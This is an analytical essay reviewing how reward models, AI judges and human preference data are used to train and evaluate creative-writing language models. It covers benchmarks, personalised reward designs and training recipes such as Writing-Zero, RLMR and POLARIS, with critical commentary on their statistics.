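A reward model can seem to judge taste when it is only detecting errors. To prevent this, Ying and colleagues first used software to remove answers with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request, about 15% of the total. Eleven evaluators, each with eight hours of training, rated answers for creative quality. Four existing scoring models picked the higher-rated answer only 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

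Ying and colleagues describe this as a 42-point fall from the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, a general test that includes factual errors and unsafe answers. But the two tests also differ in many other ways, so the 42 points don't measure the effect of removing errors. Measuring that effect would require testing the same models on similar pairs with and without errors.

The average also combines four different scoring models, one of which was built for mathematics. Another reached 62.6% in English, clearly better than chance on 1,200 pairs. The published English results for the mathematics model and one other model are identical in seven of eight genres, which suggests an error in the table.

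Three existing generative judges that reason before deciding did better, averaging about 65% across both languages. The best of them scored 81.8% in English, the highest score overall, and 73.3% in Chinese. The middle one scored 62.5% in English, almost exactly the same as the best of the scoring models.

The paper also emphasises how much each model's accuracy varies between genres. One scoring model got only 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the results for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so the genre probably has only about 11 pairs, of which this model got two right. Much of the variation between genres could therefore be chance.

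The controls are incomplete too. The answers were supposed to match in length, but the English winners averaged 1,450 words and the losers 840. A few very long winners account for part of the gap, since the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A judge that simply preferred longer answers might still have scored above 50%. Some objective faults could also still affect the ratings, because an answer could score 1 for following a rigid template, using awkward words or being in the wrong language.

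### Why the two tests favour different judges

Results on LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps judges. On LitBench, generative judges that picked a winner immediately did about as well as the scoring models, and training them to reason first lowered their accuracy to 72%. On WritingPreferenceBench, the scoring models did badly and the reasoning judges did best.

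Much of the difference probably comes from training. Fein and colleagues trained their scoring models on 43,827 pairs from the same forum as the test, while Ying and colleagues tested existing models without training them on pairs like those in their test. LitBench's best scoring model also scored close to chance on unfamiliar kinds of writing, so the poor results on WritingPreferenceBench don't show that scoring models can't learn this kind of taste.

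The labels also come from different processes. Ying's evaluators worked from written criteria, such as whether a story's structure is complete and its premise original, so a judge that reasons through similar criteria partly repeats what they did. Reddit readers could vote without considering any criteria, and may have responded to things they would struggle to explain.

Spangher and colleagues compared models trained directly on texts and people's preferences with models that saw only how each text scored on automatic checks and written criteria. The checks and criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The part they missed tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement, as they do on Reddit. A model can use this part without being able to explain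 it if it learns directly from the pairs, but it may lose some of it if it must first write down reasons. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), however, criticises scoring models because they don't explain why one story is better, which a writer would need to know to revise a story.

The quality of the reasoning also matters. LitBench's reasoning judges learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with Reddit readers only 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 74% in larger models. *UniCreative* reports 80.7% agreement for a generative judge trained to write critiques before its verdict. On the same test, scoring models reach about 78% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.1%, which match their figures on LitBench. So reasoning doesn't necessarily hurt accuracy, even when the labels are upvotes. But it doesn't reliably help on WritingPreferenceBench, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1%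 in English and the best general-purpose judge didn't use extended reasoning. To find out whether reasoning helps, researchers would need to train reasoning judges and scoring models on the same pairs and test them on both LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench.

### When language models supply the labels

Xia and colleagues reduced the cost of labels by using language models for much of the judging. In 624 of their 1,133 groups of stories, AI wrote all four stories. Four language models ranked these stories, and people checked the ranking, or made their own when the models' rankings differed greatly. If a checker couldn't decide, the models' ranking stood. In the other 509 groups, a person wrote one of the stories, and annotators confirmed that it was the best.

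Where the labels came from probably affects the scores. Another method that Xia and colleagues tried for scoring stories with a language model picked the winner in 94% of the groups written entirely by AI but in only 54% of those with a human story. The high figure may mainly show that language models agree with one another. Many existing reward models also rated AI stories above human ones, which helps explain why some picked the winner less often than the 25% expected from guessing.

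Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward models on about 100,000 pairs, only 6,000 of which used readership figures for human-written stories. In about 30,000 more, a language model had deliberately damaged a human story, for example by changing the ending so that the plot no longer made sense. Language models judged most of the rest. The reward model built on Qwen3 scored 75.0%, while the one built on Llama 3.1 scored 61.4% with the same training pairs. The choice of starting model can thus matter more than which of two methods is used to collect preferences.

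An earlier attempt used unaltered human stories as winners and AI stories as losers. The resulting model scored below 30%, probably because it learned to recognise the surface features of human prose instead of what made a story good. Xia and colleagues replaced these pairs with two AI continuations of the same story, with the winner written by a model that had seen the human author's continuation. This made the winner and loser look more alike, but may not have removed every shortcut. The stories the final Qwen model selects mix very short and very long sentences even more than the test's winners do, and Xia and colleagues suspect the model treats this variation as a sign of quality.

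## One taste for everyone or one for each person

A reward model copies the judgement of whoever supplied its training pairs. The best model on LitBench predicts what Reddit's users upvote, and the same model trained on the choices of ten poets would predict what those poets like. Developers therefore have to decide whose judgement to use. They can average a crowd's judgements, select experts, or fit a separate reward to each user.

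Training on the average of people's judgments suits anything that everyone receives in the same form. A film usually has one ending, so a studio that wants to please as many viewers as possible should train on the judgments of the whole audience. An average also works for a new user who hasn't judged anything yet, and it keeps a few people from choosing for everyone else.

### The case for experts

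The philosopher David Hume made the classic case for experts in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). Hume accepted that a feeling of pleasure can't be false, but he thought that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal was mistaken. Many people judge badly, he argued, because they lack practice, have compared too few works, are prejudiced, or miss fine details. He illustrated the last point with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics free of these failings.

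No physical evidence can prove a judgment about a story right, so it is hard to identify good critics without first deciding which stories are good. Hume used lasting admiration as an independent check, since Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years after he had pleased Athens and Rome. A company training a model this year can't wait that long. Hume also accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault, as when a reader's favorite author changes from Ovid at twenty to Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

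Several companies now sell judgements from people they select. Surge, which supplies AI labs with training data, pays poets and others to compare and comment on AI-written work, according to Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*. Contra Labs sells feedback from creative professionals and claims that those at the top of their fields can earn about $50 to $250 an hour. At those rates, having one expert compare a pair of LitBench stories would cost roughly $4 to $19, compared with 90 cents at the $12 an hour used earlier. Taste Labs, which has raised $18.5 million, is starting with design. Its investor Amplify Partners says in *Funding News* that the company begins with people vetted for strong aesthetic judgement and lets them nominate others. The essay *Can AI make an iPhone?* points out that a game on Taste Labs' website praises visitors' taste whichever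 designs they pick, although the company's business depends on some people having better taste than others.

Surge's chief executive says models with taste are inevitable and will arrive very soon, while Contra's says no model can have taste and people will always have to supply it. Both companies have a commercial interest in expert feedback, and neither claim is evidence that experts agree with each other.

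In the studies described earlier, expertise was associated with more agreement about singing, but not about speech or the effects of artworks. A panel can also agree because of how its organisers chose the members. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) note in *PAL* that the researchers behind a widely used collection of summary comparisons kept only the labellers who agreed well enough with the researchers' own choices. Choosing members by nomination probably has a similar effect, because people tend to nominate those whose taste they respect. High agreement on such a panel is weak evidence that independent experts would agree.

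### What a single score leaves out

An objection to both crowds and experts is that the model still learns a single score, which is a compromise between people's tastes. Choosing different raters only changes who is happy with the compromise, and training harder on the score pushes every output closer to it. Individual readers should also lose more as quality rises, because the best story for a particular reader is unlikely to be the one with the highest average score.

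Suppose that 60% of readers prefer spare prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, and that everyone picks their own style 90% of the time. The share of all choices that go to spare prose is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Fitted to both groups together, the Bradley-Terry model scores spare prose higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Fitted to each group separately, it would give gaps of about 2.2 in opposite directions. A policy that always picks the style with the higher combined score writes spare prose every time and pleases 58% of readers. With a separate reward for each group, it would please 90%.

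Collecting more votes would only measure the 58% share for spare prose more precisely. A panel made up only of people who love ornate prose would lower the share of satisfied readers to 42%. Personal rewards would not help if every reader wavered, picking spare prose 58% of the time. Ruling that out requires a record of who cast each vote. If each reader chooses between the styles twice, 82% of the divided population would choose the same style both times (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 51% of the wavering population (0.58² + 0.42²).

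The best reply to the objection is that nearly everyone dislikes certain faults. Readers who like spare prose and readers who like ornate prose both want a plot that makes sense, and hardly anyone wants a portrait with six fingers on one hand. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) give some evidence for this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries, who then talked to 21 language models and rated the responses. Participants also rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with little spread, while matching the user's own values averaged 54, with wide variation.

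A single score can therefore help a lot while a model still makes mistakes that everyone dislikes. The objection to a single score becomes stronger once those mistakes are gone, for the same reason that people agreed so little about faces of middling attractiveness. Amplify Partners describes a similar order for Taste Labs' work, first helping models avoid bad outputs and later fitting good ones to a particular community, audience or user.

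### Four ways to build a personal reward

Training a separate reward model for each user works poorly because each user makes too few choices to learn from. PRISM contains about 20 comparisons per person. When *EXACT* (2026) tested a separate add-on to the reward model for each of ten PRISM users, accuracy was between 50% (the same as guessing) and 59%, depending on the underlying language model. Better methods learn most of the reward from all users together and fit only a small part to each individual.

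That small part can be a vector, which is a short list of numbers for each user. A shared network gives every output several scores, and the user's numbers say how much each score counts:

reward for user i = w_i1 × score 1 + w_i2 × score 2 + …

Suppose the two scores stand for suspense and description, and story A gets 2 and 0 while story B gets 1 and 2. A reader with weights of 1 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 1.4. A reader with weights of 0.2 and 1 gives them 0.4 and 2.2, and so prefers B. In practice the network learns its own scores, which don't come with names. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use two scores and focus on finding good starting weights. During training, their method adjusts the weights to fit some of a person's choices, tests them on the rest, and then changes the starting point so that the next adjustment works better. A new user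 then needs only a small correction. New users supplied about three conversations in the tests on PRISM, and 50 comparisons in tests on summaries of Reddit posts. If a user's choices contradict each other, the corrections partly cancel and the weights stay near the starting point.

Variational preference learning instead treats a person's taste as a hidden variable, z, and infers it from a few choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads between two and eight of the user's earlier choices and outputs a range of plausible values for z, described by an average and a spread. The reward model then scores an output using both the output and a value of z from that range. Training maximises

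average of log P(the user's choice given z) − distance between the encoder's range and a standard range

The first term rewards correct predictions. The second keeps the encoder near a default taste unless the choices give it a reason to move.

The gains were large on artificial users. Poddar and colleagues created one user who always preferred the more helpful answer and another who always preferred the more honest one, and removed the pairs of answers on which they agreed. A shared model scored 50% and variational preference learning 75%. With four such users, the figures were 53% and 61%. The shared model had little chance on these tests because it can't satisfy two people who want opposite things. To imitate inconsistent users, the researchers reversed some of the choices the encoder read. The method still beat the shared model with a quarter of the choices reversed and matched it with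 half reversed, when the choices carry no information. In simulated control tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number a user had to answer.

Poddar and colleagues found another problem with training a single policy for many users. Choices show only differences between rewards, so the reward model may spread one user's rewards over a much wider range than another's, which makes the policy harder to train. They replaced each reward with the probability, between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer the output to others in the dataset.

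The third design describes each person as a mixture of a few prototype users. In PAL, each prototype is a point in a space of outputs, and a user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. The model predicts that the user will choose whichever output lies closer to that point. A new user has to make only enough choices for the model to estimate the weights, though more prototypes require more choices. Chen and colleagues tested PAL on pictures with added colour filters, using two artificial groups that liked different colours. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices and a shared model 75.4%. On real comparisons of Reddit summaries, however, PAL predicted 59.7% of choices with five prototypes and 59.3% with one. Erratic answers would tend to pull a user's weights towards a mixture of prototypes, or towards the wrong prototype if the user gave only two or three answers.

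Finally, a language model can judge on someone's behalf after reading a description of that person. The description may contain only demographic facts, so a new user doesn't have to label anything, or another model may write it from the person's earlier choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses three of these, and writes out an analysis before giving a score, which makes it slower than an ordinary reward model. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) infers a user's criteria from pairs of liked and disliked pictures, then scores new pictures on each criterion. A profile written by the user is not affected by a few careless choices, but it may not predict the user's choices well. In PRISM, the qualities that people called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a response.

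*PersRM-R1* (2025) judges outputs against a few examples of a person's writing and has one of the highest accuracies for text. It scored 93.8% and 94.6% on two collections, where a general reward model scored 68% and 69%. Researchers mainly use these collections to identify authors by style, so the scores may show that the model recognises how someone writes, which is easier than predicting what that person would enjoy reading.

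### What an inconsistent user costs

The example of spare and ornate prose shows why consistency matters. If new readers pick their own group's style 90% of the time, a single choice identifies their group correctly 90% of the time. A policy that writes in the style they chose would please 82% of them. With three choices from each reader, a policy that follows the majority would please 88%, close to the maximum of 90%.

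Now suppose that readers pick their own style only 60% of the time. A shared reward pleases 52%, and even a perfect personal reward can't please more than 60%. Personalising from three choices per reader raises the figure to 53%. Identifying a reader's group with 95% confidence would take about 65 choices, as many as it takes to find the majority's favourite in an audience split 60/40. Inconsistency therefore reduces the possible gain from personalisation and increases the number of labels needed to achieve it.

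### Results with real people

Cai and colleagues compared all four designs with a shared model, using real people's choices. The written profiles came from SynthesizeMe, a method that uses a language model to describe each user based on their earlier choices.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PRISM | Accuracy on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Weights for each user | 64.9% | 69.3% |
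| Hidden variable | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| Prototype users | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| Written profile | 64.4% | 68.1% |

Only the weights beat the shared model on both PRISM and the summaries. Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% on PRISM, but they used a newer underlying model than most of the other methods did, so the like-for-like gain is half a point. The gain on summaries was larger, possibly because each person supplied more comparisons.

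Cai and colleagues' model was only 38% accurate for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst. They take these to be people with unusual or inconsistent preferences, but luck could explain the figure equally well. If everyone had ten test pairs and the model had a 65% chance of being right on each, accuracy would average about 37% for the unluckiest tenth and about 53% for the unluckier half, which matches the 53% reported for the worst half. With so few test pairs per person, these results can't show that some users are harder to predict than others.

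Accuracy on recorded choices is only an indirect measure of whether people like what a personalised model produces. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do by bringing back 530 PRISM participants two years later. Each talked to four versions of the language model Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the generic model, and the second was trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM choices. The third had the same kind of training plus a learned vector for each participant, and the fourth was given a written profile of the participant. Training for the second and third versions used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

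Participants chose the personally trained model's first response 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the generic model's 22.0% and the profile-reading model's 17.7%. Most of the improvement over the generic model thus came from pooled training, which used other people's choices as well as the participant's own. The personal model's further gain was borderline statistically significant. After a full conversation, the two trained models didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first, though the personal one scored about 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. Participants said they would pay 33 cents a week more for the pooled model than for the generic one, and 43 cents more for the personal one.

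Much of the profile-reading model's disadvantage came from length, because it gave the shortest answers and people preferred longer ones. Its poor result is therefore weaker evidence against written profiles than it seems.

The gains may be so small because the datasets hide differences in taste. Chen and colleagues blame strict instructions to raters. In Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of image comparisons, people agreed on 94% of the training pairs that more than one person had judged. A personal model has almost nothing to learn from such data. But PRISM gave its raters no definition of a good response, and personalisation gained little there too. Inconsistent ratings are probably part of the reason. In *PRISM-X*, participants both rated and ranked the four models after each conversation, and their top-rated and top-ranked models matched only 69% of the time. Kirk and colleagues also suggest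 that a pooled model learns some personal taste from the requests themselves, since people who ask for similar things may want similar answers. PRISM's responses were also usually under 50 words, which leaves much less room for differences in taste than a story does.

Pictures may offer more scope for personalization. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) gives each user a set of weights over existing image scorers and reaches about 90% accuracy, but on artificial users whose choices came from weighted sums of those same scorers. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) is more convincing. Its model builds a new user's vector from 15 rated pictures by blending the vectors of five earlier users, and it predicted individual ratings better than every model it was compared with, including HPSv3. Those models were used without retraining, though, so some of the advantage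 may come from the new training data. A fairer comparison would train a shared model on the same ratings without identifying the raters.

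## AI judges, rubrics and published texts as sources of reward

People can supply enough judgements to test a writing model, but rarely enough to score every attempt it makes during training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write eight stories for each prompt and compared every story with every other, for a total of 28 comparisons. A person who reads a pair of LitBench stories in four and a half minutes would need about two hours to make the comparisons for one prompt, and the training ran for more than a thousand steps. Developers therefore leave most of the judging to automatic scorers, which they guide with people's judgements, written criteria or published books.

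The recipes in use all rely on some version of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy writes several answers to the same request, and each answer gets a reward. Training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward in the group) / spread of rewards in the group

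If four stories written for the same request score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6, so training favours the first story, has no effect on the second and discourages the other two. The scorer only has to identify which attempts are better, not how good each one is in absolute terms. All these methods assume that judging is easier than writing, so a model that can't yet write a good story may still pick the best of its own attempts.

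### Comparing a model's attempts with each other

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI judge for Chinese writing tasks, built at the technology company Alibaba. The judge reads a request and two answers, writes down the principles that matter for that request, uses them to criticise both answers, and scores each from 0 to 10. To train it, the researchers started with 30,000 pairs of written answers in which people had chosen the better one. They kept about 10,000, mostly pairs where an existing reward model also rated the winner well above the loser. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote example critiques for 1,000 of these pairs, and the researchers used only the 500 on which it agreed with the human choice regardless of which answer it was shown first.

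After learning to imitate these critiques, the judge was trained on its own outputs. It received +1 for giving the human favourite the higher score and −1 for giving it the lower one, with a smaller reward if the scores were less than two points apart. Jia and colleagues call this a verifiable reward, but it only verifies a match with one recorded human choice, which another reader might not have made.

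The judge then supplies the reward for training a writer, through a method called bootstrapped relative policy optimisation, or BRPO:

1. The policy writes a group of G answers to one request, for example 16.
2. The program draws one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares each answer with the reference, giving them scores S_i and S_ref.
4. The win or loss becomes the advantage directly:

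   A_i = R_i = +1 if S_i > S_ref, and −1 otherwise

5. If |R_1 + R_2 + … + R_G| / G is above 0.6, the program discards the whole group.

If the reference is the sixth best of 16 answers, the five better ones earn +1 and the ten worse ones −1. A different reference might turn some of those losses into wins, but over many draws good answers win more often. The fifth step removes groups in which nearly all answers beat the reference or nearly all lose to it. With 16 answers, it keeps a group only if between 4 and 12 win. Because the reference always comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves. This resembles self-play, where the opponent also improves, except that here a judge decides who won.

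Writing-Zero, the model trained this way without first imitating example answers, rose from 1.23 to 3.84 on the researchers' own test. Training the same initial model with an ordinary scalar reward model raised its score to 2.83. These scores came from another reward model, which the researchers had trained on preferences about the test's prompts. People judged only Writing-R1, a related model that had already learned from examples. In 166 comparisons with the model it was trained from, they rated Writing-R1 better 47 times, equal 106 times and worse 13 times, a 60% win rate if a tie counts as half a win. Against a version trained with the scalar reward model, they rated it better 28 times, equal 120 times and worse 18 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

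*Rewarding Creativity*, from another Alibaba group, describes a similar judge for fiction. Professional screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of story continuations but recorded only their choices, so Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasoning. On about 1,400 pairs, it agreed with the screenwriters whichever continuation it saw first. The judge learned to imitate the reasoning for those pairs and practised on the rest, where confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers counted three times as much as confident correct ones. The researchers also added new pairs on which several AI models all agreed. This saves labelling, but the added pairs can only teach the judge what those models agree on.

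Motwani and colleagues dispense with human labels altogether. In their recipe, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, the judge is a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. For one criterion, such as plot coherence, the judge compares all pairs among the eight stories, and each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Every 100 steps, the program adds a new criterion. The total reward is

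reward = w_1 × win rate on criterion 1 + w_2 × win rate on criterion 2 + …

where the newest criterion has a weight of 1/2 and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With three criteria, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The researchers chose 100 steps after training models on a single criterion for 200. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

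Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from the small model Qwen3-4B and the other from a trained version of it. They preferred the trained version's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, about the rate expected if 89% of people preferred the same story in each pair, so the differences were mostly easy to see. The starting model was also weak. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred even the trained version to Qwen3-8B, the next larger model in the family, in only 40% of comparisons.

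The reported gains beyond 1,000 steps depend on GPT-5.2 as well. By its verdicts, the win rate over the original model reached about 75% at step 1,300, while a model scored against a fixed rubric levelled off between 55% and 65%. Most of this advantage seems to come from comparing stories instead of scoring them one at a time:

| Training method | Win rate over the original model, judged by GPT-5.2 |
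|---|---|
| Scores on a fixed rubric | 57.5% |
| Scores, with criteria added over time | 55.7% |
| Comparisons on a fixed rubric | 69.6% |
| Comparisons, with criteria added over time | 73.9% |

Once the judge was comparing stories, adding criteria gradually raised the win rate by about four points. Changing their order mattered at least as much, since three other orders gave win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%. The measured improvement also depended on the AI judge. On a second set of prompts, the win rate was 69.3% with GPT-5.2 as judge and 59.2% with Claude Opus 4.5.

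### Adding a pass-or-fail check

A moving story can still fail to follow instructions, for example by running to 900 words when the request asked for 500. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a quality score with a check that the answer follows such instructions. The quality score comes from a reward model that Tencent trained on 200,000 pairs labelled by people. For the check, another language model lists the request's requirements and tests the answer against each one. An answer passes only if it meets them all.

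The obvious way to combine the two is to put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and average them, but then a beautifully written answer that breaks a rule can still end up above the group's average, and training will reinforce it. Liao and colleagues instead subtract a penalty δ from every answer that fails, and make it just large enough to push all of them below the average. For n answers, of which k fail,

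δ ≥ (n × best score among the failures + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

where γ is how far below the new average the best failing answer must end up. Suppose that three answers score 9, 8 and 2, that the second breaks a rule, and that γ is 1. Then δ is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4, and the scores become 9, 4 and 2. The average falls to 5, so training favours only the first answer. If every answer in a group fails, the program throws the group away.

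The penalty gives rules absolute priority over quality. For example, two answers might score 8 but run slightly over the word limit, while a duller one scores 5 and stays within it. The penalty is then 6 and the adjusted scores are 2, 2 and 5, so training favours the dull answer. That makes sense for an advertising slogan with a strict limit, but less so for a short story that goes a few words over.

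Most of the published results come from automatic tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the language model Qwen2.5-32B an average writing score of 6.14 out of 10 before this training and 7.93 after it, compared with 7.13 for simple averaging. In a separate test, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose from 83.4% to 86.7%. Training on quality alone lowered that share to 80.4%, and training on the check alone lowered the writing score to 5.73.

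Human evaluators compared answers to 200 requests. They preferred the new method to quality-only training in 45.5% of cases and to simple averaging in 33.5%; the rest were ties and losses. The abstract instead reports a win rate of 72.75%, which equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%. If Liao and colleagues calculated it that way, they counted losses as ties.

### Using published stories

Published fiction reflects one kind of human judgement, because an editor chose it. The simplest way to use it is to train a model to imitate it, but with a small collection this can make the model's writing worse. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B to imitate 1,388 stories from 100 anthologies. Its score on their rubric fell from 18.5 to −60.6, and it wrote far more than requested.

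Their better recipe uses the same stories as examples for comparison. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first writes a prompt that could have led to each story. The policy then writes five stories for that prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash scores them together with the human one:

score = merits − faults + bonus − penalty

The rubric awards up to 100 points for six merits, including character and narrative arc, and deducts up to 151 for ten faults, including predictability and over-explanation. A bonus and a penalty of up to 8 points each cover anything else. The researchers added overwrought language to the faults after models trained for the merits began to write purple prose. Separate deductions cover repetition and departures from the requested length.

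The human story gets an advantage too:

advantage of the human story = α × (its reward − average of the five AI stories) / spread of the five

where α rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 training steps. If the AI stories average 0.4 with a spread of 0.1, and the human story earns 0.7, its advantage at full weight is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Training then makes that story more likely, but only because the judge rated it higher. A human story that scored below the AI average would count as an example to avoid.

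The resulting model, POLARIS-9B, cost just under $500 to train, and none of its training stories was longer than 4,000 words. On requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words, GPT-5.4 gave POLARIS-9B's stories an average of 44.1 on the same rubric, compared with −11.8 for the original model and 71.4 for human stories. POLARIS-9B's stories averaged about 72% of the requested length, which is longer than any story it was trained on. A version trained without the human stories scored 37.7 on these requests and 49.7 overall, compared with 44.1 and 52.1 for POLARIS-9B. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI judge and its rubric, although the human stories may have helped at greater lengths. Each version had only one training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

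In the human evaluation, two annotators rated 60 texts without knowing which model had written them. POLARIS-9B won 67.5% of comparisons with its starting model, counting ties as half, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 80%. It won 51.2% against Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times its size. These percentages are consistent with 40 ratings per comparison, probably from both annotators rating 20 prompts. Agreement between the annotators' overall scores was only about 0.36. The prompts came from general writing tests, and one asked for the background to a study of supermarket software, so the evidence about very long stories still comes from AI judges. The annotators liked the model's voice but often complained of heavy language and contradictory details.

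### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, use published books instead of a judge's scores. They gathered 30 recent novels and trained on 1,004 chapters from 22 of them. For each chapter, a language model receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what happens next. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the model then calculates how probable the author's real chapter is with and without the plan.

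The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For a chapter of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(each token given everything before it))

The improvement that a plan brings is

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan) × 100

A plan that lowers the perplexity from 12.0 to 11.7 improves it by 2.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 between 1% and 2%, and 1 from 2% upwards. These are small changes, since a plan with a 2% improvement makes each token of the real chapter only about 2% more probable on average.

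A high reward therefore shows that the plan helped one particular model predict what the author wrote, not that the plan is good. A plan for a different and better chapter would probably get no reward, because the reward depends only on predicting the author's version. The calculation is also the same for a dull chapter as for a brilliant one, so taste enters only through the choice of books. During training, nobody looks at the chapters the model would write from its plans.

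Participants who worked in creative writing later compared the chapters, making 20 judgements for each pair of methods. They preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans to chapters written without a plan 76.5% of the time, and to chapters written from an untrained model's plans 64.7% of the time. These figures match 13 and 11 wins out of 17, probably because Gurung and Lapata left out ties. A result of 11 out of 17 could easily be due to chance. Chapters written from an untrained model's plans beat those written without a plan 66.7% of the time, so some of the benefit came from having a plan at all. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity correlated with people's preferences at 0.33, so it is a weak guide to any single chapter. In early trials, participants almost always preferred the author's real chapter to the generated ones.

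The recipes save different kinds of human work, and each takes its taste from somewhere else:

| Recipe | Human labels needed | Source of taste | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing-Zero, Jia and colleagues | About 10,000 pairs, chosen with a model trained on 200,000 | Alibaba's annotators and written principles | The judge often disagrees with people |
| Screenwriters' judge, *Rewarding Creativity* | Over 4,000 pairs | Screenwriters and AI models | Extra labels repeat what AI models agree on |
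| RLMR, Liao and colleagues | 200,000 pairs | Tencent's annotators | One broken rule outweighs any amount of quality |
| Rubric Curriculum RL, Motwani and colleagues | None, but people write the criteria | The criteria, as a small model understands them | The judge never improves |
| POLARIS, Rajendhran and colleagues | None, but it uses 1,388 published stories | A rubric, Gemini 3 Flash and anthology editors | It depends heavily on one AI judge |
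| Next-chapter reward, Gurung and Lapata | None, but it uses 22 published books | The authors of those books | It rewards only the path the author took |

### Is judging easier than writing?

In mathematics, people can often check a proof that they could never have found. Motwani and colleagues argue that something similar holds for stories, because a writer has to search through a vast number of possible texts while a judge only has to assess the ones in front of it. They define a gap between the two abilities as

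gap = average quality of the model's pick from N attempts − average quality of a single attempt

To measure it, they had Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt and choose the best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, even when the Qwen3 model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of attempts and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one.

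This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Suppose a model writes two stories whose quality differs by d, and picks the better one with probability p. On average, its pick is better than a random one by (p − ½) × d, which is positive whenever p is above 50%. A judge that was right 51% of the time would therefore pass, so the result shows only that the model's choices contain some information about quality. GPT-5.2 also judged the quality, so the test measures whether one AI model agrees with another.

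AI judges often agree only modestly with people about writing. On two tests of Chinese writing, Jia and colleagues' judge picked the human favourite 57.5% and 54.8% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 53.0% and 46.8% of the time. Their scalar reward model, trained on far more pairs, reached 64.7% and 62.8%. The fiction judge in *Rewarding Creativity* agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the screenwriters on about a third of the pairs when it had to pick their favourite in both orders of presentation. Guessing separately in each order would match them on a quarter. The best general-purpose judges did better on other tests, reaching 73% on LitBench and 69% on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench. Agreement is limited partly because people disagree with each other.

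A weak judge can still provide a useful training signal. If it picks the better of two answers 57.5% of the time, that answer receives an average reward of 0.575 − 0.425 = 0.15 on BRPO's scale from −1 to +1, which favors it in training. If the judge's errors are random, these small effects add up over thousands of comparisons.

But Jia and colleagues' own results suggest that much of their judge's error isn't random. They had it judge each pair eight times and took the majority verdict. If its errors had been independent, this would have raised its accuracy from 57.5% to about 66%. Accuracy rose only to 59.2%, so the judge was mostly repeating the same mistakes, and more comparisons can't remove those.

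A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee that it will work well in training. The scalar reward model was the more accurate of Jia and colleagues' two scorers, but a model trained from scratch on its scores drifted into gibberish.

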